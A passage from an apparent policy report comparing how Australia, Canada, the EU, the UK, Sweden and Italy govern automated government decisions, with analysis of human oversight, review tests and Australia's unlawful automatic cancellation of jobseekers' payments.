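From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's privacy principles must state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decision their programs make and which decisions programs "substantially and directly" inform, according to Legal 500's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2026). This should reveal some systems that recommend a result for an official to sign. At present it is difficult to find out even which agencies use automation. iTnews reports that the information commissioner reviewed 23 agencies with authority to automate and found only four that disclosed doing so. The new policies will not tell applicants why a program refused them, because they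 will describe only kinds of decision.

### Canada's impact levels

Canada's federal government limits automation according to how much harm a decision could do. The Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, sets these limits. It is an internal policy of the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration. The board revised it in June 2025 and gave departments until 24 June 2026 to bring existing systems up to the new requirements. The directive covers software that assists an official's judgement as well as software that replaces it, so a department cannot avoid the directive by calling its system a recommendation tool.

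Before using a system, a department completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire whose score places the system in one of four levels.

| Level | Share of the maximum score | Likely effects | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Little impact, brief and reversible | Software may decide |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | Software may decide |
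| III | 51–75% | High, lasting and hard to reverse | A person must decide |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high and irreversible | A person must decide |

Some questions ask about effects on people's rights, health and economic interests. Another asks whether the system will replace human decisions that require judgement or discretion. Answering yes raises the score but does not by itself require a person to decide. A discretionary decision to waive a $15 fee could stay at Level I, while a deportation that followed automatically from a recorded fact might reach Level IV even though it involves no discretion.

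Safeguards can lower a system's level. If a department earns at least 80 per cent of the points available for measures such as consultation and data checks, the method takes 15 per cent off the system's impact score. A system that scores 54 per cent would drop to about 46, and so from Level III to Level II. A human would then no longer have to make the final decision, although it would matter just as much to the applicant. Data checks make errors less likely, but they cannot determine what the public interest requires, so they are a poor substitute for a human decision where judgement is needed.

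The department fills in its own questionnaire and may prefer answers that keep its project at Level II. Publishing the results gives outsiders a chance to object. The directive also makes a senior official, normally the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, responsible for meeting its requirements. National-security systems are exempt, so the directive may not cover some decisions that a government bases on the national interest.

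The directive is a policy, so it cannot give a department the legal power to automate decisions. Only legislation can do that. Canada's immigration statute, for instance, expressly lets officers use automated systems to make decisions. Courts review these decisions in the usual way. In *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023), a man refused a work permit complained that officials had used software called Chinook to process applications. The Federal Court found that an officer had made the decision, and considered whether it was fair and reasonable.

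### Article 22 of the EU regulation

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has a legal effect on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the person has given explicit consent, if the decision is necessary for a contract with them, or if EU or national law authorises the decision with suitable measures to protect them. A licensing authority would normally have to rely on the third exception.

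The article does not distinguish between calculation and judgement. A fully automated pension assessment needs authorisation, and so does a fully automated refusal on public-interest grounds. A national parliament could authorise both, provided each had suitable safeguards.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to avoid the rules on decisions based "solely" on automated processing by adding an official at the end. A German credit agency, Schufa, had calculated the probability that people would repay their debts, and lenders decided whether to give them credit. The court held that producing the score could itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could apply to a score that officials nearly always follow when judging the public interest.

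In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of circumstances in which automated decisions are allowed. The main practical change is that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. The proposal would keep the exception that matters most to public authorities, which covers decisions authorised by law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must both agree before the proposal can become law.

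### The British replacement

The United Kingdom kept a version of Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to permission with safeguards. An organisation no longer has to find an exception before it automates most significant decisions. In its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee*, the charity Public Law Project objected that this removed people's right to meaningful human involvement in such decisions, except where the decisions used special-category data, such as information about health, ethnicity or political opinions.

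The Act still requires explicit consent or a specific legal basis for special-category data. Criminal convictions are not in this category, so an old assault conviction would not entitle an applicant for a security licence to the extra protection.

The new Article 22A treats a decision as fully automated when no person was meaningfully involved in making it. Anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about somebody. With Parliament's approval, the minister can make regulations specifying that particular kinds of case do or do not have meaningful involvement. These regulations could stop agencies from counting a glance at a screen as meaningful involvement, but a less scrupulous government could use them to allow it.

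If a significant decision is fully automated, the organisation must give the person information about it and let her make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, distinguishes this intervention, which comes after the decision, from human involvement during it. The difference matters for discretion because an official who reviews a refused application starts with a result and a complaint about it. The Act does not oblige her to consider the application afresh. She may ask only whether the refusal was defensible, even though the statute governing the application required someone to ask what the public interest called for.

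The safeguards may also miss some rule-based decisions. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*, a law firm's account of draft guidance from the data-protection regulator, reports that the provisions cover software that evaluates a person but not software that only applies a rule set by a human. Suppose a minister writes a rule that refuses a licence to anyone whose main investor has been investigated in the past five years. A department could argue that its program only applies the minister's rule. But the rule contains a judgement about the applicant, made before anyone had heard of her, and she may need the safeguards more than someone whom a system has individually assessed. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the regulator to write a statutory code of practice. The code would be a good place to settle whether the safeguards cover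 such decisions.

The Act has different rules for the police and the intelligence services. Police can postpone the safeguards for reasons such as national security if a person meaningfully reconsiders the decision as soon as practicable. For the intelligence services, a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no person an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. Even an unused opportunity would apparently take the decision outside the rules. National-interest decisions that rest on intelligence may therefore get less protection than decisions on ordinary licence applications.

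None of these provisions gives a public body the power to automate. Public law determines whether it has that power, as Lord Sales told the government's lawyers in his 2025 lecture. Summers, in *For AI to serve the public, we need comprehensive reform*, argues that data protection law is the wrong place to settle the question. He would let the amount of human involvement depend on how much empathy, judgement or discretion a decision needs. The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, added public-sector automated decisions to its programme of work in September 2025. The Commission could use the project to consider how rules that judges developed for human officials should apply to software. Parliament would have to approve any changes to statutes that it recommends.

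### Sweden's general permission

Section 28 of Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since July 2018, is perhaps the shortest such rule. It allows a decision to be made by one official, by several together or automatically. It does not exclude decisions that involve discretion or evaluation, and an authority does not need a special statute to automate each type of decision.

The Act also still requires authorities to be objective and proportionate, to investigate each matter as thoroughly as its nature requires, and to give clear reasons for decisions that affect somebody more than slightly. A program that refused a licence "in the public interest" without referring to the applicant's circumstances would probably breach the last two requirements. Sweden therefore controls automated decisions mostly through requirements that also bind human officials. One advantage is that a decision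 is judged by how well the authority made it. But an applicant usually has to appeal before anyone enforces those requirements, and by then she may have lost a season's work because of a poor decision.

Until July 2022, local government legislation let council committees delegate decisions only to people. Councils can now automate decisions as well, but not those a committee has to make itself, such as decisions about individuals that raise a question of principle, which are often the cases that need the most judgement.

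Article 22 also applies in Sweden. Lawyers can disagree about whether a provision as brief as section 28 authorises automated decisions with the "suitable measures" to protect people that Article 22 requires. If it does not, an authority that relied on section 28 to refuse a licence would have broken European law even though it followed Swedish procedure.

### Italy's two rulings

Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, changed its position on discretion within a year, in two rulings on an algorithm that assigned newly recruited teachers to schools under a 2015 reform. Some teachers were sent to distant provinces or given a different age group to teach, although colleagues ranked below them had received the posts they wanted, and nobody could explain why.

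In April 2019 (ruling 2270), Italy's Council of State welcomed algorithms for large standardised procedures but held that an authority could not leave discretion to software. The authority had to exercise its discretion when designing the system, and the rule had to give a definite answer for every case, however unlikely. The court treated the algorithm as an administrative rule that people must be able to understand and judges must be able to review in full. Few drafters could write a rule that answers every case, for the reasons Hart gave about rules in general.

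In December 2019 (ruling 8472), the same court saw no reason in principle to limit algorithms to decisions without discretion, because both kinds of decision are ways of pursuing the public interest. But it set conditions. People must be able to find out that an algorithm was used and understand its logic. The algorithm must not be the only basis for the decision, so someone must be able to check its result and confirm or reject it. It must not discriminate, and the office that holds the power remains legally responsible for the outcome. The ministry lost this case too, because the teachers could not find out how the system had placed them.

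The second ruling is more workable because it does not require an authority to foresee every case, and it gives an official a chance to catch those it missed. But if the official must be able to reject the result, the court allowed something closer to assisted discretion than to fully automated discretion.

Italy's Law 132 of 2025, on artificial intelligence, lets public administrations use AI to support their decisions, but a person keeps the power to decide and is solely responsible for the result. A machine-learning system could propose refusing a licence, for example, but an official would have to make the decision.

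### One refusal under six sets of rules

In the security-licence example, the Minister could refuse a licence if the Minister considered refusal in the public interest. Suppose the same power exists in each country and officials may normally exercise it for the minister. The applicant is a self-employed woman whose living depends on the licence. A language model reads her file, including police suspicions about her investor, and issues a refusal that no official has seen. The file contains no special-category data.

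| Rules | Authority for the software | Effect of the harm to her | Can the model refuse her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | An express provision, with a named person responsible | Not part of the legal test | Not without that provision, and even with it the refusal may be a fetter |
| Canada | Legislation, plus the impact assessment | Decides whether a person must make the final decision | No at Level III or IV, possibly at Level II |
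| United Kingdom | A power under public law | Brings in the four safeguards | Data law allows it, public law may not |
| EU, Article 22 | EU or national law with suitable measures | Brings in the restriction | Only if such a law authorises it |
| Sweden | Section 28, subject to Article 22 | Greater need for investigation and reasons | Yes under section 28, doubtful under Article 22 |
| Italy | The 2019 conditions and the 2025 law | Not the main test | No, a person must decide |

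If the licence were for playing music in a park at weekends, the Canadian directive could allow automation, because losing the licence would do little harm. An Australian agency would still need authority to automate the decision, since that requirement applies to trivial statutory decisions as well as grave ones. If Parliament passed a clear authorising provision, the Australian obstacle would largely disappear, but the Canadian directive would still require a person to make Level III decisions.

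An Australian provision modelled on the disability scheme would exclude the language model for a different reason. It would let a program act only on circumstances that the chief executive has listed and that a computer can identify objectively. A computer cannot objectively identify "police suspicions serious enough to outweigh the hospital's need for guards". The agency could list "investor convicted of fraud" instead. The program would then be lawful, but it would apply a narrower test than the one in the licensing Act.

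Legal protection also depends on who the applicant is. If the woman had set up a company and the refusal concerned only the company, the British and European data rules might not apply, because they protect people, not businesses. The Canadian directive and the Swedish procedural duties could still cover the refusal. The difference is odd, because the family would lose the same income either way.

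If an official signs the refusal after reading the model's summary, her signature removes most of the need for an authorising provision in Australia, because she has formally decided. In Britain, the four safeguards no longer apply if her involvement was meaningful. In the EU, the decision may fall outside Article 22 unless she drew strongly on the model's output. The signature also meets Canada's requirement for a human final decision, at least in form. Agencies under each system therefore have some reason to add a signature, which raises the question of how to test whether it represents a decision.

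An agency comparing these rules should first establish that it has legal authority to automate the decision. Neither a right to human intervention nor a low impact score makes a refusal lawful if the software had no power to make it. If the licensing Act required the Minister to decide *personally*, an Australian agency would not need to compare the rules further, because after *Davis* even an official's careful refusal would be unlawful.

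## Dividing a decision between a system and an official

An official's signature can satisfy several of the laws described above, at least in form. Whether she has really decided anything depends on what the system did before the file reached her and how much work it left her.

Once an agency has broken a power down into its elements, it can divide the work in five main ways. The table applies them to the Registrar's part of the security-licence decision.

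| Design | What the official still does | How the system can shape the result |
|---|---|---|
| Checking objective elements | Judges qualifications and fitness | A false match with a criminal record can end the application early |
| Approving clear cases | Decides every application the program has not approved | Officials see only the harder applications and may come to expect refusals |
| Sorting by complexity | Decides every application | Officials may read a "complex" file more suspiciously |
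| Recommending an outcome | Accepts or rejects the proposal | Agreeing takes less work than disagreeing |
| Summarising the file | Decides from the summary, the file or both | Officials cannot weigh a fact they have not seen |

### Checking the objective elements

Suppose 10,000 people apply for the licence and 200 of them have a disqualifying conviction. A program checks the applicants against criminal records and correctly classifies 99 per cent of those with a disqualifying conviction and 99 per cent of those without. It will flag 198 people who have one and 98 who do not. Even at that accuracy, about a third of the 296 people it flags have no disqualifying conviction.

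At five minutes each, an official could check all 296 in about 25 hours, so the program should report a possible match and show the record behind it instead of rejecting the applicant. This design is the closest to the Administrative Review Council's advice, and it leaves the evaluation to the Registrar. It saves little time if most of the work is judging fitness.

### Canada's automatic approvals

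Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) lets programs approve part of a routine application. Applicants for a visitor visa must be eligible for the visa and admissible to Canada, which involves security and criminal checks. According to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, a program can approve eligibility. An officer then checks admissibility, makes the final decision and can overturn the program's approval. The program cannot refuse anyone or recommend a refusal. In a similar system for visitors already in Canada, officers approve most of the applications that the program does not approve.

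The visitor-visa system began with a 2017 pilot on online applications from China. Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, an immigration lawyer's account based partly on government records, describes two sets of rules. The department's Beijing office wrote one set using statistics and past cases. Software produced the other from past applications by building a decision tree, which divides applicants by one characteristic after another. If officers had approved one of the resulting groups consistently enough, its characteristics could become a rule for approving later applicants.

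Staff review these rules before use, and the system does not change them on its own. But rules based on past approvals can preserve old preferences. If officers used to favour salaried applicants over equally genuine self-employed ones, salaried applicants might now also get the faster route.

IRCC had already used analytics on more than a million applications by January 2022, when it extended the system to all visitor-visa applications from outside Canada (IRCC, 2022). Across all its programmes, this kind of automation has assessed more than seven million applications, according to IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. The visitor-visa models were still in use in February 2026, when *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (IRCC, 2026), a briefing for the minister, repeated that none of the department's systems could refuse an application or recommend refusal. In *Luk v Canada*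 (2024), the Federal Court held that using algorithms to process applications is not unfair in itself (Meurrens Law).

The department told a parliamentary committee that its system made eligibility assessments 87 per cent faster for simple files. If that means 87 per cent less time, a ten-minute assessment would take 78 seconds. The same briefing, IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), states that the department sends a percentage of the program's approvals to officers for full review. It gives neither the percentage nor the results of those reviews, and the 2026 briefing gives no error rates.

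Reviewing automatic approvals can reveal people whom the program approved too easily, but not whether officers treat everyone else more harshly. Suppose officers would refuse 1,200 of 10,000 applicants, and a program correctly approves 7,000 of the others. The officers now see only the remaining 3,000, of whom 1,200 deserve refusal, so their refusal rate rises from 12 to 40 per cent. No applicant's case has become weaker, but an officer who refuses a larger share of applicants may start to read an ambiguous bank statement more suspiciously.

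Canadian officers learn in training that the lack of an automatic approval is not a recommendation to refuse, according to a government answer in Parliament published by openparliament.ca (2024). To check whether officers have become harsher despite this training, the department could put some files that the program would have approved, unmarked, into their ordinary queue. If officers refuse 6 per cent of these files but only 1 per cent of similar files that they know the program approved, their expectations are probably affecting their decisions.

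An approval-only design can also make a system's effects look smaller than they are. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) covers two such tools for work permits. The department said that the stakes were very high and that the system would make assessments requiring judgement or discretion. Yet it rated the effects on applicants' rights, health and finances as little or none, largely because the tools could not refuse anyone. This reasoning leaves out any effect on the people the tools do not approve. The assessment placed the system at Level II, where the Canadian directive does not require a person to make the final decision.

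Canadian software can give final approval to some other applications without an officer. One example in IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* is the electronic travel authorisation, which most visitors who do not need a visa must get before flying to Canada. In 2018 the department approved 3,943,626 of these applications and refused 35,371, or just under 1 per cent, according to IRCC's *PACP* (2023). These totals include decisions by both officers and software. Approval-only automation suits such a scheme because nearly everyone qualifies and officers have relatively few doubtful cases to consider.

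### Low-risk drones in Australia

An automatic approval can harm people other than the applicant. Australia, for example, regulates drone noise. According to the Australian Government's *Drone noise approval*, an operator who completes the online form may need no approval, receive one automatically or have to make a full application. In a full application, officials can ask about flight locations, operating hours and contact with the community, and they can attach conditions.

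Under regulations made by the Australian Government (2021), the Secretary of the department "may" approve an application and must give reasons for refusing one. The wording suggests a discretion, so the program appears to be using it in favour of operators whose answers indicate a low risk. If those answers are wrong, the department can revoke the automatic approval after complaints and require a full application, but by then neighbours have put up with the noise and had to find out where to complain.

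Most operators will probably be exempt or receive automatic approval, according to the Australian Government's *Noise policy*. The department's page on the scheme does not give the number of approvals, revocations or mistakes. Unmanned Airspace's *Faster airspace access at more Australian airports now available to drone operators* reports more than 1,400 automated authorisations, but these belong to a separate scheme for flying in controlled airspace.

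### Sorting, recommending and summarising

Sorting could influence decisions even though it leaves every one of them to an official. The Canadian department sorts study-permit applications so that officers with suitable experience receive them. An applicant under 21 with complete documents and nothing adverse on file might count as less complex. The manual for the work-permit tools says that the groups are administrative and don't indicate an applicant's risk. But the department's AI strategy describes some of its sorting systems as identifying "straightforward and low risk" applications. An officer who knows this could reasonably infer that the other applications are riskier. Meurrens Law raises the same concern about visitor visas.

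An agency can reduce this influence by hiding the group from the official who decides. The Canadian department does something similar with a fraud-detection tool that flags applications for further verification. It does not share the tool's outputs directly with the officers who decide the applications, so they should base their decisions on what the verification finds rather than on the flag.

The influence of a recommendation depends on when the official sees it. An official who sees "refuse" before reading the file may read it looking for reasons to agree. The agency could make her record a provisional view first, then show her the recommendation and require an explanation if she changes her mind. She would have to read every file properly, so the agency would save much less time. A recommendation that saves a lot of time on an evaluative decision probably does so by replacing some of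 the official's reading.

Summaries can mislead even a conscientious official, who cannot tell from a summary what it has left out. In *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of responsible AI in the public sector, a UK interviewee described a social worker who had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment. The summary contained something completely different, and the client might have received the wrong care plan if the social worker had not read it and noticed. This second-hand account doesn't show how common such errors are, but an official who had never seen the assessment would have been much less likely to catch this one.

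Canada's immigration department uses software to write notes that summarise basic information about each applicant, but it does not allow generative AI tools such as ChatGPT to support decisions on applications. An agency that wants to use a language model for summaries could ask officials to read 200 complete files and list the facts that influenced them, then check whether the summaries include those facts. If the summaries omit an important fact in 3 per cent of files, about 90 people in every 3,000 could be affected. The agency should also link each statement in a summary to the page it came from, although the links would not reveal facts the summary omits.

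### Changing the law instead

An agency can avoid dividing a discretionary decision if the legislature replaces the discretion with a rule. Australia did this in 2021 when it exempted drones weighing 250 grams or less, and those used for purposes such as farming, firefighting, policing and recreation, because their size, use and location made significant noise unlikely (Australian Government, 2021). Most drones emit 55 to 69 decibels, compared with 65 to 95 for traditional aircraft.

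Exempt operators do not need to apply for approval, so neither a program nor an official has anything to decide. Their neighbours lose some protection, because the department has no approval to revoke if, for example, a farmer flies a drone beside somebody's bedroom at dawn.

A rule can benefit some claimants and harm others. Suppose an agency may waive a $200 fee for people in hardship. Of the 1,000 people who ask, 700 have a concession card. Officials waive the fee for 450 of the cardholders and 150 of the others. Parliament then changes the law so that the agency must waive the fee for every cardholder and nobody else. Another 250 cardholders get a waiver and 150 people without a card lose theirs, so the total rises from 600 to 700.

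Cardholders also know in advance that they need not pay, and they do not have to describe their debts to a stranger. If the agency charges them anyway, they can point to a clear legal right. But the people who lose out may include the one in the greatest hardship, such as a woman who left a violent husband last week and has not yet applied for a card. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide explains that policymakers give agencies discretion so that they can respond to individual circumstances like hers.

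Parliament could instead require the agency to waive the fee for cardholders and leave officials their discretion over everyone else. Software could then approve the 700 cardholders, and officials could consider the other 300 requests. If officials still waived the fee for 150 of those, the agency would grant 850 waivers, which would cost it $50,000 more than the old system. This is often better than removing the discretion completely, provided officials do not start treating the lack of a card as a reason to refuse.

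### Whether people correct the system

Most of these designs rely on people to catch the system's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the American researcher Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that called for human oversight. He concluded that people generally could not do what the policies expected, and that the policies made flawed systems seem safer than they were. He wanted agencies to show that the proposed oversight worked before they adopted a system.

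Earlier studies found that people sometimes relied on automation too much and sometimes ignored it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises a 1999 experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which people performing a flight task followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present. By contrast, a 2018 study by Stevenson found that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back towards their old practice.

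A more recent trial with working officials was more encouraging. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied child protection workers in an American county. Teams of about five met every weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate, with only minutes for each. In a trial with a sample of 4,681, the teams could see an algorithm's score for a random set of families. The score, from 1 to 20, rated the risk that the authorities would place a child in foster care within two years. The workers could ignore it, but they consulted it in at least 73 per cent of decisions.

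Children in the group with the algorithm later had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries than those in the control group. An index of harm, based on hospital records, fell by 0.05 standard deviations. The teams did not investigate more families overall, or more of the children with high scores. Their notes suggest that the score led them to discuss things it did not measure, such as a recent change in the family's circumstances. The improvement was greatest in complicated cases, including those where workers had expressed uncertainty.

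Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income roughly halved, but these changes were not statistically significant. Black children made up only 4 per cent of the sample. Workers with the algorithm investigated low-scoring Black children less often, with no detectable increase in harm to them.

Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams with the algorithm did better than the algorithm would have done alone. This result is less certain because it comes from simulations, which were needed because letting the algorithm decide alone was legally and practically impossible. The researchers had registered the experiment in advance, but it belongs to a wider research programme that the tool's developer helps lead. A similar trial in another agency could not reliably measure the effects on children, partly because of the pandemic.

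The trial is good evidence that officials can use a prediction without automatically following it. The officials in the trial had information that the algorithm lacked, knew what its score was based on, and discussed each case with colleagues. An official working alone with a proposed refusal and a short summary has none of these advantages. Later hospital records also helped show which of the trial's decisions had worked, but a public-interest decision may have no comparable outcome.

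Officials who override a system can also make its decisions worse. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2025), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang examined American bail judges who could override a risk algorithm. Most made less accurate decisions when they overrode it, while a minority did better than the algorithm. An agency therefore needs to know whether its officials ever override the system and whether they do so in the right cases.

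### The time left for judgement

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 applications. A program approves 7,000 and sends 3,000 to officials. A proper review takes 20 minutes, so the 3,000 files need 1,000 hours. If the agency has funded only 200 hours, officials have four minutes for each file. Reading a 30-page file in that time would allow eight seconds a page and leave no time to think or write.

An agency can end up in this position by overestimating how much time automation has saved. Say officials used to spend three minutes on each of the 7,000 easy files, or 350 hours, and 1,000 hours on the difficult ones. The program now handles 70 per cent of the files, but those files took only 26 per cent of the 1,350 hours. A manager who cuts the hours by 70 per cent will leave 405, or about eight minutes for each difficult file. Cutting the remaining hours by about half would leave roughly four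 minutes.

With 200 hours, the agency could instead review 600 files properly and leave 2,400 people waiting. It could also approve more applications automatically and accept more mistakes, or ask for more money. A minister or Parliament can see the drawbacks of each of these choices. Giving every file four minutes hides the inadequate review, because the applicants all receive a decision with an official's name on it.

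Four minutes is sometimes enough. Five child protection workers who discuss a family for four minutes use 20 minutes of staff time, and they bring different information to the discussion. Four minutes may also be plenty for checking whether a document is missing. The agency should measure how long officials take when they do the work carefully, and base the time allowed on that.

### Tests of meaningful human involvement

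Britain's statutory definition of human involvement, described in the previous section, does not specify how long an official must spend on a decision or what they must read. An auditor, a court or the agency could use the following tests to examine what officials do.

| Test | What to examine | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to depart | Manuals, delegations and the steps on the screen | Only disagreement needs a supervisor's approval |
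| Access to the full file | Which documents officials can open, and how often they do | Officials usually see only the summary |
| Time | Hours per file, including how much they vary | Officials get four minutes for work that takes 20 |
| Reasons written by the official | Reasons from a sample of decisions | The same paragraph would fit a hundred applicants |
| Departures compared with blind decisions | Files decided again without the system's output | Officials who see the output disagree with it much less often |

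Formal authority to reject a system's recommendation is of little use if it is hard to exercise. If accepting takes one click but rejecting takes a form and a call to a supervisor, a busy official has a strong reason to accept. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* uses the term "tracing" for the ability to link a system's behaviour to a human who understood it and could influence it. A signature from an official who could not change the result would not meet this definition.

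Computer logs can show whether an official opened the original application, but not how carefully she read it. They can also show how unevenly officials divided their time among files. An agency that spends 200 hours on 3,000 files averages four minutes per file, but it might spend two minutes on each of 2,700 files and 22 minutes on each of the other 300. This may be reasonable if the officials picked out the 300 after seeing enough of every file. If a program picked them, it has in effect decided which applicants receive serious consideration.

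The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide suggests that systems should require decision-makers to state and record their reasons. Standard wording is adequate for a refusal over an unpaid fee, but not for one based on a judgement about somebody's character. Chinook, the software in the *Haghshenas* case, can generate refusal notes, according to Meurrens Law. A message tells officers to write an individual note if the generated one does not reflect their reasons. The message is useful, but an official who starts with a finished paragraph may look for a reason to keep it. She should write down the facts that persuaded her before seeing any draft, even if software then turns her notes into a letter.

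A low departure rate proves neither that officials are rubber-stamping nor that the system is accurate, although agencies sometimes treat it as evidence of one or the other. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, so both depend on whether the advice was right in each case. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations on objective questions, and 20 are wrong. One official finds and corrects all 20. Another changes 20 recommendations at random, which corrects fewer than one of the errors on average and introduces about 20 new ones. Both have a departure rate of 2 per cent, but the first official leaves no errors and the second leaves about 39.

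A higher departure rate would not settle the question either. An official who changed 100 of the 1,000 recommendations at random would correct about two errors and introduce about 98.

An agency can compare the departure rate with the results of blind re-decisions. It gives a random sample of files to other officials, who have the full file and enough time but do not see the system's recommendation or the original decision. Suppose that in a sample of 200 files, the original officials departed from the recommendation in four (2 per cent), while the second group reached a different result from the system in 30 (15 per cent). With a sample this size, the true rate for the second group is probably between 10 and 20 per cent, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If the original officials also had less time, the agency would need to give both groups the same time to find out how much of the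 gap comes from seeing the recommendation.

For an objective question, the agency can then look up the right answer and see which group made fewer mistakes. The blind officials may have been wrong, and the recommendation may have helped the others notice something. For an evaluative or discretionary decision, the agency should have a second blind official decide each file, because two officials may disagree without either making a mistake.

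Suppose the two officials who decide without seeing the system's recommendation disagree in 28 of the 200 files, or 14 per cent. The system then differs from an official about as often as another official does, so a test that measured only agreement would reveal no problem. But when officials see the recommendation, they accept it in nearly every file, including most of those on which they would otherwise have disagreed. In those files, the recommendation determines which of two outcomes is adopted when both may be lawful, and the system's designers have more influence over the result than the officials who sign. The agency could stop showing recommendations in the kinds of case where officials deciding without them most often disagree, and fund enough time for officials to decide those cases.

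## Cases in which judgement was removed or handed to software

The tests of human involvement assume that an official has a decision to make. In 2022, Australia's Parliament gave officials discretion over penalties for jobseekers, but they kept using software that did not allow for it.

### Automatic cancellation of jobseekers' payments

People who receive unemployment benefits in Australia usually have to look for work, attend appointments and complete other tasks. The Targeted Compliance Framework, which began in 2018, penalises those who repeatedly fail to do so. Private employment-services companies record the early failures as demerits. A person may enter a "penalty zone" after five demerits and two checks on whether she can meet her requirements. There, the first failure costs her one week's payment and the second costs two. After the third, she loses the payment altogether, has to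 apply again and receives nothing for four weeks.

Until 8 April 2022, Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, had to impose that last penalty and cancel a person's payment if she had persistently failed to meet her requirements and did not satisfy an official that she had a reasonable excuse. An amendment then changed "must" to "may" in the law. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains that officials then also had to consider whether cancellation was an appropriate response in the person's circumstances. The government's notes to the bill gave the example of somebody who misses a morning appointment but attends later the same day.

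The amendment had made cancelling a payment a choice, separate from judging whether the person had a reasonable excuse. Officials still judged the excuse, but as soon as one recorded that there was no reasonable excuse, the system cancelled the payment as it had before the amendment, without anyone considering whether to cancel. Between April 2022 and July 2024, this happened 985 times, to 964 people.

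The Ombudsman found the cancellations unlawful. The Secretary's general authority to use computer programs did not make them lawful, because a program that cancels every time is not exercising a discretion. A general promise of human involvement would not have prevented the error, because every case already involved an official. The official answered the question about the excuse, and the software then cancelled without anyone considering whether it should.

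### Why the software stayed the same

Classification was the first step to fail. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which was responsible for the policy, believed the amendment would only bring the law into line with existing practice, so it treated a new choice as if it were still a duty and did not change its procedures or software.

In April 2021, a month before the bill reached Parliament, Services Australia asked the department for more detail about the removal of "must" and called it "critically important" to meet. The two agencies met four days later, and the department repeated that it did not expect any process to change. The Ombudsman found no record that Services Australia raised the matter again. The department's policy staff assumed that the lawyers knew how much of the process was automatic, while the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood what the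 new words meant.

Routine testing was unlikely to find the mistake because the department checked its software against its business rules, which nobody had updated when the law changed. A system can pass such tests and still produce unlawful decisions, so the Ombudsman advises agencies to start testing from the legislation.

In September 2023, outside lawyers advising the department on another matter noticed the problem. The department received draft legal advice in March 2024 and stopped the cancellations on 4 July, almost ten months after the first warning. It made no public announcement at the time. The Commonwealth Ombudsman thought the department should have acted soon after the draft advice, and concluded that it had left jobseekers to bear the risk instead of bearing it itself.

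A person on $715.10 a fortnight, the lowest rate quoted in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), lost about $1,430 over four weeks without payment. The report adds that First Nations people made up 46 per cent of those affected, compared with an average of 16 per cent of people using the employment service. Almost a quarter of those affected had a recorded difficulty such as mental illness, homelessness or a recent traumatic separation.

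### What an official might have decided

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later reviewed all 985 cancellations, which provides some evidence of what would have happened if officials had used the discretion. Its instructions required reviewers to ask whether a different decision "may have been taken". By 1 December 2025 the department had recommended immediate compensation in 651 cases, totalling $936,124.80, an average of about $1,438.

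Officials would not necessarily have spared two-thirds of these people, because "may" is a low threshold. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations repaid people whenever the original decision had overlooked relevant information in the records, according to its *Payment cancellation decisions for persistent mutual obligation failures*. An official who had read those records in 2022 might still have cancelled some of the payments.

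On the other hand, the records were poor. The Commonwealth Ombudsman observed Services Australia's interviews with jobseekers and found that the background notes from employment companies were often minimal and generic. In one three-month period in 2024, 61 per cent of findings that a person could not meet their requirements rested on newly disclosed information. A manual process would have helped most if the official had spoken to the person before deciding. An official who only read the file and clicked "cancel" would have made a decision that looked lawful without learning, for example, that the person had just left a violent partner.

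The Ombudsman also criticised the compensation process. People whom the department did not compensate at first had to supply information about events, some of them more than three years old, even though the agencies had made the mistake. He thought the department should have invited everyone to describe all their losses before it decided.

### Repairs and resumed penalties

In December 2025 the government announced funding for human decision-makers. According to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), they will consider each person's circumstances, including family violence and the risk of homelessness, before reducing or cancelling a payment because the person failed to meet requirements. The Point (2026) reports that the whole package costs $44 million.

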